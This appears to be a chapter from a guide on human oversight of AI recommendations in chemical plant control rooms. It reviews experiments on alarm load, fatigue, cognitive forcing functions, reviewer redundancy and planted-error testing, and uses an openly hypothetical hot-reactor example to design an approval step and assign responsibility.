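Alarms take up much of the attention operators need to check recommendations. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, about 150 alarms a day (one every ten minutes) are likely to be acceptable for one operator, and about 300 (two every ten minutes) are the most an operator can manage. Over short periods, according to the magazine, the kind of alarm matters more than the count, because some take much longer to deal with.

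The IChemE Safety Centre counts an alarm flood as starting when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops below five. Its target is for floods to take up less than 1% of the time, and it rates anything above 2.5% as poor. Even 1% is about 1.7 hours a week, and a wrong decision would probably do the most harm during those hours.

At Milford Haven, the alarms made it harder for operators to respond well, and the screens gave them no overview of the process. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists a valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. The operators could have discovered this only by comparing the valve's displayed position with other evidence, such as flows and levels, during the hours when they had the least time.

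An AI recommendation adds to this load because someone has to read it, judge it and respond. Suppose a console already receives one alarm every ten minutes, and the plant installs an assistant that sends recommendations at the same rate. The operator now has two messages to handle every ten minutes, which is the most the magazine considers manageable, but a plant that counts only alarms will not notice the increase.

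### The formaldehyde plant experiment

AI advice could also reduce operators' workload by sparing them a search through alarms and procedures. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues tested this in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) with 47 chemical engineering students in the simulated plant, which makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Amazu and colleagues designed the plant's 80 alarms to include nuisance alarms and alarm floods.

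After an hour of training, each student worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes:

1. The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails, and the student has to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand.
2. The tank's main nitrogen supply fails. The student has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime.
3. A temperature controller fails, and adjusting the cooling water by hand doesn't help. The student has to call a supervisor, who sends someone to the equipment, and keep the reactor from overheating until the repair is done.

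Every student could see written procedures on the screen. One group also had a box with AI advice, which named the likely cause of the fault, sometimes before any alarm sounded, and listed only the steps the situation required. A probabilistic model identified the fault and a suitable range for the setting, and a reinforcement learning model then chose an exact value. If that value fell outside the range, the software showed only the range.

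The students with AI advice acted sooner. A separate analysis by the same team, covering 21 people in each group, gives these averages:

| Time to first control action | Without AI advice | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | 276 s | 107 s |
| Nitrogen supply fails | 267 s | 63 s |
| Temperature control fails | 190 s | 117 s |

The difference in the last scenario could be due to chance. The differences in the other two are large, though the earlier warning may explain part of them.

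Eye tracking showed that students with AI advice looked more at the advice and less at the procedures. They also opened fewer of the detailed displays for each part of the plant. They reported less workload on average but scored lower on situation awareness. The final outcomes, such as a safe plant, a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. Abbas and colleagues also report better "overall performance" with the advice, but they graded it by recovery time, which makes it mostly another measure of speed.

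The advice helped least in the most demanding scenario. As the number of alarms grew, students with the advice followed it less precisely and reported more workload than in the easier scenarios.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe what observers saw during the sessions. Many students preferred the written procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they realised they were running out of time. Others tried to follow both. The advice and the procedures largely overlapped, but students sometimes thought the two conflicted, became confused and stopped using the AI. Some who used it skipped essential steps and failed to fix the fault.

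In the last scenario, the supervisor told students to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest, but none of them managed to. Alarms could also draw an operator away from a half-finished check, even if the check matters more.

### How far to trust these results

The number of participants is uncertain. Abbas and colleagues report 47 people but describe groups of 23 and 25, which total 48, and some of their results cover fewer people. A discrepancy of one person can't explain a gap of two or three minutes in reaction time, but the smaller differences between the groups deserve caution.

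The reduction in workload is one of these. In the team's separate analysis, the overall workload score did not differ by more than chance would explain. Of its six components, only frustration was clearly lower with the AI advice.

The finding on situation awareness is harder to interpret because Abbas and colleagues report in their abstract and conclusion that awareness increased with the advice, but in their results and discussion that it decreased. They measured it in two ways. The groups rated their own awareness about equally in questionnaires after each scenario. The lower scores came from questions that observers asked while the students were working.

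But the observers did not ask both groups the same questions. According to Amazu and colleagues, students without the AI had to say which alarm they should verify first and why, while students with it had to say what the advice was about. The observers also questioned the AI group as early as the second minute, but many of the others at about the sixth, so the AI group had less time to understand the situation. The advice may well have reduced awareness, since students who received it opened fewer displays, but the scores are weak evidence of how much.

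For human oversight, the experiment's most serious limitation is that the advice was never deliberately wrong. Abbas and colleagues treated the advice as the best possible action and counted any departure from it as an error. A student who accepted everything without checking would therefore have earned a perfect score on that measure, and one who paused to check would have seemed slow. The experiment can't show how many students would have followed wrong advice (a commission error). It also can't show how much harm lower awareness does, because a poor grasp of the plant matters little while the advice is right.

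The participants were students, who rated their familiarity with control rooms at about 2 out of 5. Experienced operators would find the right procedure faster, so the advice might save them less time.

Abbas and colleagues also trained a statistical model to recognise when a student was likely to fail, using records of the plant and the student's actions. It was 95.8% accurate in the last scenario. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) also uses operators' behaviour to predict whether they will respond correctly to alarms. Abbas and colleagues suggest that software could use such a prediction to offer to take over, with the operator's consent. But the operator would then have to judge this additional recommendation while already struggling.

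### After a night without sleep

Plants run at night, when operators are tired and few engineers are around to help. In their spacecraft simulation, the Berlin researchers found that people checked more when they were tired.

In one experiment, 32 engineering students worked one session by day and another from 4 to 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students did the night session first. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, with six faults per block. Students diagnosed the faults by hand in the first and last blocks and had an automated aid in the middle three. The aid only named the fault for half the students, while for the others it also carried out the repair once they confirmed.

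Near the end of the second session, the aid gave its only wrong diagnosis. Sixteen students met it by day and sixteen at night.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Time from alarm to first repair order, with the aid | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
| Needed readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The seven students who followed it by day had opened, on average, 61.5% of the readings they needed for that fault, while the nine who rejected it had opened all of them. At night, nearly everyone kept checking thoroughly. The researchers suggest that the students knew they were tired and took more care to compensate.

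Because of this care, students reported more effort at night and became slower at their side task of clicking on an icon. A night operator who concentrates on the assistant's messages may similarly be slower to notice something the assistant has missed.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single night in a laboratory, and only eight people followed the wrong diagnosis. The students also had to deal with a fault about every seven minutes, which gave them a reason to stay awake, whereas a plant operator on a fifth consecutive night shift may go hours with nothing happening. The researchers suggest that the students may have checked more to stay involved and fight off sleepiness. If so, tired people may check more mainly when they have little else to do, and the finding may not hold during an alarm flood.

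### Bainbridge's argument about practice

The EDPS quotes Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper for its doubts about whether people can monitor automation. The paper also contains an argument about skill:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including situations that they did not foresee.
2. The operator therefore has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than routine control.
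3. People acquire that skill, and keep it, by controlling the process often and seeing the results.
4. Automation takes away this practice, so the more reliable it is, the less prepared the operator will be when it fails.

Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually learned to run it by hand, but their successors would not have. At the ENEOS Materials tower, operators used to adjust the valves about 30 times in an eight-hour shift. Someone hired after the AI took over may rarely have adjusted them by hand, but would have to if the AI failed.

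Operators also need time to learn what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a process by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must suddenly take over from a machine, or judge its advice within a few minutes, doesn't have that long.

The evidence since then supports part of this argument. Among the Berlin students, only those whose aid carried out the repairs failed to improve at manual control. In the sleep experiment, students with the same kind of aid had the most trouble returning to manual work at night. But diagnosis did not suffer overall. Students identified 92% of faults correctly by hand at the start of a session and 96% after two hours with the aid.

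These experiments measured changes over hours, but Bainbridge was concerned with changes over years. Researchers have studied long-term effects much less, so plant managers can't look up how quickly their operators' skills will fade.

One reply to Bainbridge is that an aid can free attention for checking. When students in the sleep experiment had the aid, they kept up better with recording the carbon dioxide level and, by day, responded slightly faster to the icon. Most used some of the time they saved to open the readings behind each diagnosis.

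However, the researchers had told those students to verify every diagnosis, and the evidence was one click away. Students who received advice at the formaldehyde plant also had time to spare, but they opened fewer displays than the others. People seem to use the time they save to check the advice when checking is easy and clearly part of the job.

The reply is therefore strongest for routine diagnoses and weakest for rare emergencies, in which the operator has to run the plant without the aid. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impossible. At the hot reactor, an operator could spend half an hour a month diagnosing old temperature problems from the recorded readings, without the assistant, and then compare the answers with what the maintenance crew found. This would exercise the knowledge needed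 to check the assistant.

### Which checks fit into the time available

The 12 minutes in the assistant's message is how long the extra cooling water needs to work, so the operator must decide before those minutes begin. If the reactor is still heating up and will reach the safety system's limit in 20 minutes, the operator has 20 − 12 = 8 minutes to decide. The times below are for a practised operator and, like the rest of the example, are invented.

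| Check | Time needed | Done within 8 minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the second thermometer | 10 seconds | Yes |
| Compare the two cooling water temperatures | 1 minute | Yes |
| Find the pump's limit in the repair report | 1 minute | Yes |
| Call the neighbouring unit about its water supply | 2 minutes | Yes |
| Simulate the change with clean and with dirty tubes | 3 minutes | Yes |
| Send a colleague to read the gauge on the vessel | 10 minutes | No |
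| Have the laboratory analyse the feed | 1 hour | No |
| Open the heat exchanger | Overnight | No |

The five quick checks take just over seven minutes in total, so they all fit if nobody interrupts. But suppose each alarm takes four minutes of the operator's attention. On average:

time left for checking = 8 − (8 × alarms per minute × 4)

With one alarm every ten minutes, the operator has 4.8 minutes left, enough for the thermometer, the water temperatures, the pump's limit and the phone call. With two alarms, the operator has 1.6 minutes, enough for the thermometer and one of the one-minute checks. An alarm flood leaves no time. The operator may therefore be practically unable to check an assistant's advice during an upset, even if it is easy to check on a quiet afternoon.

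Lack of practice has a similar effect. The Berlin students needed only about 20 seconds to check a diagnosis, but they had trained for four hours, and all the readings were on one screen. An operator who has to look up how much the cooling water normally warms, or find the second thermometer among two hundred numbers, might need several minutes for each of the first two checks.

Slower checks can still help if the operator starts them early. Suppose the operator sends a colleague to the gauge as soon as the message arrives, finds the pump's limit, and raises the flow to 45 after eight minutes. Two minutes later, the colleague calls to report that the reactor was on target all along. By then the extra water has cooled it by only about 1.4 °C, and the operator can return the flow to 40. If the colleague had set out only after the change, the reactor would have been more than 3 °C too cold when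 the call came.

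## Designing the approval step and testing whether it works

The operator at the hot reactor has about eight minutes to judge the advice, which is enough for the quick checks if nothing interrupts. The design of the approval step partly determines whether the operator does them.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a feature of a screen or procedure that makes people think before they can accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them online and analysed the answers of 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI recognised the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. The ordinary designs showed its suggestion and explanation immediately. The three forcing designs required people to make their own decision first, which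 they could then revise, to wait 30 seconds, or to click to see the suggestion.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped people resist wrong advice, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point. A quarter of the questions came with wrong advice, so a gain of 19 points on them should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. The smaller rise suggests that people did slightly worse when the AI was right. Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex. The three designs gave similar results, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first to a simple delay.

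Newer evidence on deciding first is more favourable. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 student teachers in China to three groups. All of them read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group recorded their own choices before seeing AI advice, one saw the advice first, and one had no AI. Half the advice was deliberately wrong.

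| | Judged first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the wrong advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct when the advice was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the advice was wrong, people who had judged first did about as well as those without AI. When it was right, judging first made a small difference that could be due to chance, but could also be a real loss, since people may cling to their first answer. The AI was wrong half the time, which nobody would accept in practice, and the benefit could be smaller when errors are rare.

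An AI's recommendation can still influence reviewers who record their own judgement first. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's, then moved about halfway towards it on average. That is reasonable if the AI is about as accurate as they are, but they moved further under time pressure, when they had less time to check whether it was right.

The EDPS suggests asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation when the task is not time-sensitive. At the reactor, an operator can tap a likely cause in a few seconds. An inspector who spends five seconds on each circuit board has no time to judge every board twice, but could do so for a random sample.

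A plant can also use operators' first answers to measure whether the assistant improves their diagnoses. In the group that judged first, Yan found that people changed a wrong answer to a right one after right advice in 19.5% of cases, and a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice in 10.3%. A plant that later learns the true causes can count the same two changes.

### Questions and checks before approval

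Another way to slow people down is to make them answer questions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some got no questions.

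People given questions about assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people given what-if questions, but neither group differed clearly from people given no questions. An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks linked the assumption questions to lower accuracy than no questions. Because the results change direction between analyses, they are weak support for either kind of question. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, although people given them accepted more flawed drafts in the simple comparison. How helpful people find such questions may therefore be misleading, and a plant should judge the questions by the errors people catch.

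A required check at the reactor can be more specific than a question about assumptions. For example, it can ask the operator to type in how much the cooling water has warmed. If someone enters the usual 10 °C when the display shows 12 °C, the software can reject the entry. This check is harder to fake than ticking a box labelled "I have verified this", which is useless because an operator can do it without looking. Requiring the operator to open a chart is only slightly better than the box, because some of the Berlin students opened the right readings without taking them in.

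The approval step can probably require only one or two such checks per message. The five quick checks at the reactor take just over seven minutes, and an operator who had to do all five for every message would soon look for shortcuts. Software should do the comparisons that need no judgement, such as checking a flow of 46 cubic metres an hour against the pump's limit of 45.

### Evidence for several options

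*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a larger change, called evaluative AI. The software helps people rule out unlikely options, then gives evidence for and against whichever ones they choose to examine. It need not recommend any of them.

In two experiments reported in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people made more accurate decisions with this approach than with a recommendation and an explanation. They over-relied on the AI less, but under-relied on it slightly more. According to *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), the better decisions took no longer.

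A later test was less encouraging. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people puzzles in which they judged whether a certain theme appeared among 16 words. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than those who got only a recommendation, and they took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds compared with 28.9.

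The two groups made different kinds of mistakes. People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present, while those who only explored the evidence needed about as much as people with no AI. Neither knowing more about the task nor being able to explore alternatives alongside the recommendation prevented this shift.

For the reactor, a lower standard of evidence would mean accepting more false diagnoses of fouling and missing fewer real ones. That might suit a plant where opening a clean heat exchanger is cheap. But a plant that wants the operator's independent judgement should hide the recommendation at first, because showing it alongside alternatives may not be enough.

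### A new approval screen for the hot reactor

The original screen had one message and let the operator accept, reject or enter another flow. Suppose the real cause today is a stronger batch of feed. A redesigned screen could work like this:

1. **Judge first.** The screen shows both thermometers, the cooling water temperatures, recent feed deliveries and repairs, and the time left to decide. The operator taps a likely cause or "don't know".
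2. **Compare the causes.** The screen lists evidence for and against each one, without marking the assistant's choice.
3. **Compare the actions.** The operator sees the simulated result of each permitted action under each remaining cause. The screen shows 46 crossed out, with a link to the pump's repair report.
4. **Approve or escalate.** The operator types in how much the water has warmed, then approves an action or passes the decision to an engineer. The assistant's own diagnosis now appears, and the operator can still revise.

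The second step might look like this:

| Possible cause | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty thermometer | None on the screen | The second thermometer also reads 4 °C high |
| Fouled tubes | 14 weeks since the last cleaning | The water warms by 12 °C, which fouling doesn't explain |
| Stronger feed | A new batch arrived this morning, and the water warms by more than its usual 10 °C | No laboratory analysis yet |

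With stronger feed, the simulation shows that raising the flow to 44 and cutting the feed by 5% cools the reactor more than raising the flow to 45. The screen should also show the pressure in the shared water supply and the neighbouring unit's phone number, because a simulation of the reactor alone can't show which unit needs the water more.

This might take an operator two minutes. When less time is left, the screen should go straight to an action that engineers have approved in advance.

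### Which recommendations need approval

Even a well-designed approval step has costs, because people also reject good advice. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer catches half the wrong ones and rejects 3% of the right ones:

- Wrong recommendations that pass: 20 × 50% = 10
- Good recommendations lost: 980 × 3% ≈ 29

Without review, all 20 errors would pass and no good advice would be lost. Review therefore prevents 10 errors at the price of 29 good recommendations. Ignoring the reviewer's time, it pays only if an error costs about three times as much as a lost recommendation. In general, review pays when:

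*w* × *c* × *E* > (1 − *w*) × *r* × *L* + *t*

Here *w* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer catches, and *r* the share of correct ones that the reviewer rejects. *E* is the cost of an error, *L* the cost of losing a good recommendation, and *t* the cost of the reviewer's time per review. If *L* is €50 and each review takes one minute at €60 an hour, the 1,000 reviews cost €1,000 in time and about €1,470 in lost recommendations. An error must then cost at least €247, about five times *L*, for the reviews to be worthwhile.

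The result depends considerably on which recommendations the reviewer checks. Suppose 12 of the 20 errors occur among the 100 recommendations made on days when new feed arrives, and the reviewer is equally good at catching errors on all days.

| Recommendations reviewed | Errors caught | Good ones lost | Review pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10 | 29 | 3 times a lost recommendation |
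| The 100 on new-feed days | 6 | 3 | 0.4 times |
| The other 900 | 4 | 27 | 7 times |

Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* describes a manufacturer whose AI works all night and leaves a long queue of recommendations for people to approve in the morning. It suggests sorting decisions by how serious the consequences are, how easily someone can reverse them and how uncertain the case is. At the reactor, the rules might be:

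| Recommendation | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Small flow change in the usual range, with the thermometers in agreement | Software, within fixed limits |
| Larger change within the limits, or a diagnosis that would send out a maintenance crew | Operator |
| Change outside the limits, disagreeing thermometers, or a shortage in the shared water supply | Engineer |

The rules should also allow for a return to closer oversight after a repair or a switch to a new feed supplier. Small changes can again require the operator's approval until the assistant has a good record under the new conditions.

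For the part an engineer must check, a plant can use its existing procedure for changing equipment or operating limits, as CISA and its partner agencies advise. Someone describes the change, engineers assess the hazards, and an authorised person approves it. This procedure suits a proposal to run the pump permanently at 46, but it may take days. Even an engineer on call may need 20 minutes, so the plant must also decide what happens in the meantime. It could authorise operators in advance to raise the flow to 44 and cut the feed by 5%.

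Escalation is also useful for reporting repeated errors. Gaube and colleagues describe how a real-time overseer can flag a risk to the people who can redesign or retrain a system. For example, an operator who has rejected three diagnoses of fouling in one week, each after a feed delivery, needs a way to tell the engineer who maintains the model, or the operator will have to keep catching the same error.

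### A second reviewer

If one person catches 70% of errors and a second does equally well on the errors the first missed, together they catch 1 − 0.3² = 91%. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives this calculation and explains why pairs rarely catch that many. People may put in less effort when someone else is doing the same job, which psychologists call social loafing.

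Cymek tested this by having people search images that simulated mammograms, either alone or in pairs. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither put in less effort, and pairs found more targets than people working alone but also raised more false alarms. When the second inspector could see the marks, that inspector searched for less time and raised fewer false alarms than the first, and pairs still found more targets than individuals.

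Cymek summarises earlier simulations of chemical plants, which had similar results when people checked one after the other. But in one study where two people monitored automation at the same time, each checked so much less that together they verified no more of its decisions than one person working alone.

An operator reviewing an AI's output is like a second inspector who can see the first one's marks. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects in images of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had supposedly inspected them. The robot marked every defect in the first 240 images, then missed five in the last 80. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while those working alone found 4.2. Both groups searched almost all of each board, so the students working after the robot were probably paying less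 attention to what they saw.

A plant also has to decide what happens when two reviewers disagree. Using the earlier rates, and assuming that their mistakes are unrelated:

| Rule | Errors caught, out of 20 | Good recommendations lost, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10 | 29 |
| Either of two can reject | 15 | 58 |
| Both must reject | 5 | 1 |

It makes sense to let either reviewer reject a recommendation when an error could destroy the reactor, and to require both to reject it when errors do little harm. Under either rule, the second reviewer should see the readings but not the first reviewer's decision or the assistant's diagnosis.

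### Why the approval rate says nothing

Many companies can easily report how often people approve AI advice. The figure looks like a measure of oversight, but very different reviewers can have the same approval rate. These four each review the 1,000 recommendations:

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Wrong ones accepted | Right ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 20 | 0 |
| Makes no mistakes | 98% | 0 | 0 |
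| Rejects 20 at random | 98% | about 20 | about 20 |
| Catches half, rejects 3% of the right ones | 96% | 10 | 29 |

The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that officers were careless, because how often they should have followed the system depends on how often it was wrong.

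To judge an approval step, a plant needs to know how many wrong recommendations people catch and how many right ones they reject. It should also compare people who have the AI with people who don't. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) did this for a legal task, reviewing requests for court rulings against people who had not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes but relied on some, and its correct advice improved their accuracy more than its wrong advice reduced it.

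### Planting errors

Natural errors are too rare for a plant to measure its catch rate quickly. If a plant gets ten recommendations a day and 2% are wrong, it needs 500 days to collect 100 errors, and someone has to discover every one of them. The alternative is to insert errors deliberately and count how many of them people catch.

Airports have long done this. Software adds images of guns, knives or bombs to the X-rays of 1–4% of passengers' bags, and immediately shows the screener whether a suspicious item was one of these fictional threats. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners who did well on them also tended to do well when testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items through.

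The inserted images were easier to detect than the real items, though, so a screener who scores 90% on them may find fewer than 90% of real threats. Some images look artificial, and screeners may learn to recognise others. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who only see fictional threats may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the software indicates that it contains no fictional threat.

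How many errors a plant must plant depends on the precision it wants. For a catch rate *p* measured with *n* errors, the 95% margin is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If reviewers catch 50% of 100 errors, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 100), or about 10 percentage points. With 20 errors it is 22 points, too wide to distinguish a poor approval step from a good one. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 400 errors.

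Those 100 errors are enough to measure the approval step across a whole team, but not for each operator. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener were enough for a rough comparison of individuals, as long as the average screener detected fewer than 90% of the items. When a score affects someone's job, they recommend a more reliable measure, which took 214 tests per screener on average, and ideally one that took 481. Few plants could run that many tests, so plants shouldn't use planted errors to rank or punish operators.

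An airport can plant threats during normal work because a fictional gun can't hurt anyone. In a live control room, an operator might act on a planted recommendation and disturb the real process. Even if the software blocked the change, the operator might already have sent a colleague to a valve or ignored a real alarm. A simulator is safer:

1. Replay recorded plant data on a training console with no connection to the live control system.
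2. Plant all five kinds of error from the hot reactor, some of them small.
3. Have an engineer confirm that the available evidence could expose each error. If it couldn't, the screen needs changing.
4. Mix the errors with right recommendations, so that the test also measures how many of those people reject.
5. Record each decision, the time it took and the readings the operator opened.
6. Give the answers at the end. Immediate feedback is better for training, but someone who has just missed an error will check the next recommendation more carefully and distort the measurement.

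Twenty operators could each judge 50 recommendations, five of them wrong, in under two hours at two minutes per recommendation. With 100 errors in total, the margin of error on the share caught will be somewhat wider than 10 points, because one person's answers tend to be alike. Operators will probably catch a larger share in the test than at work, because they know they are being tested and because people miss more errors when errors are rare. In the test 10% of recommendations are wrong, compared with 2% in real use.

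The size of the planted errors also affects how many reviewers catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had replaced some of the ratings with wrong ones. The experts caught 29% of ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. A plant that tests its operators only with large errors will therefore overestimate how many ordinary ones they catch. Overall, the experts caught 44% of the errors and disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, a plant reviewer checking 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, would catch about 9 of the wrong ones and reject 98 good ones. Review would then be worthwhile only if following a wrong recommendation did at least about 11 times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

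DNV's *Optimizing Human-AI Collaboration for Trustworthy and Responsible Industrial AI* recommends simulating time-critical situations to test and improve people and AI together. At the reactor, half the sessions could include an alarm every few minutes. If operators catch 60% of the errors in quiet sessions and 20% in busy ones, the plant can't rely on their approval during an upset.

### Who answers for an approved error

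After an accident, the log will show who pressed "approve". The EDPS warns against making that person a scapegoat and advises investigators to ask, for example, why the system let alerts pile up. DNV calls it risky and ethically questionable to make people the last line of defence against AI failures.

Blame also changes decisions before anything goes wrong. Suppose an operator thinks a diagnosis has a 30% chance of being wrong. Accepting a wrong diagnosis costs the plant €4,000, and rejecting a right one costs €400. The expected cost is €1,200 for accepting and €280 for rejecting, so the operator should reject. But if the shift report lists every rejection as lost production and nobody traces the cost of wrong approvals, accepting is safer for the operator. If the plant instead punishes every approved error, operators will reject or escalate good advice to protect themselves.

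Production targets can have the same effect as blame. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but managers set targets for the number issued, and many staff processed them without proper review. Measuring how quickly plant operators clear recommendations gives them a similar reason not to check.

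A fairer arrangement makes each person responsible for what they control. The operator is responsible for making the checks that the screen and available time allow, and for reporting doubts. The process engineer is responsible for the limits, the required checks and the tests with planted errors. The production manager is responsible for workload and targets. Manufacturing Today adds that one named manager should remain responsible for each area of decisions, even when AI does most of the routine work.

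After a failure, investigators need to know what the operator's screen showed and how many alarms were waiting. Suppose an operator approved a flow of 46 cubic metres an hour and the pump failed. If the screen had crossed out 46 and the operator overrode it, the operator has to explain why. If the repair report that would have warned the operator was still in an engineer's inbox, the plant needs to fix how it files repair reports.
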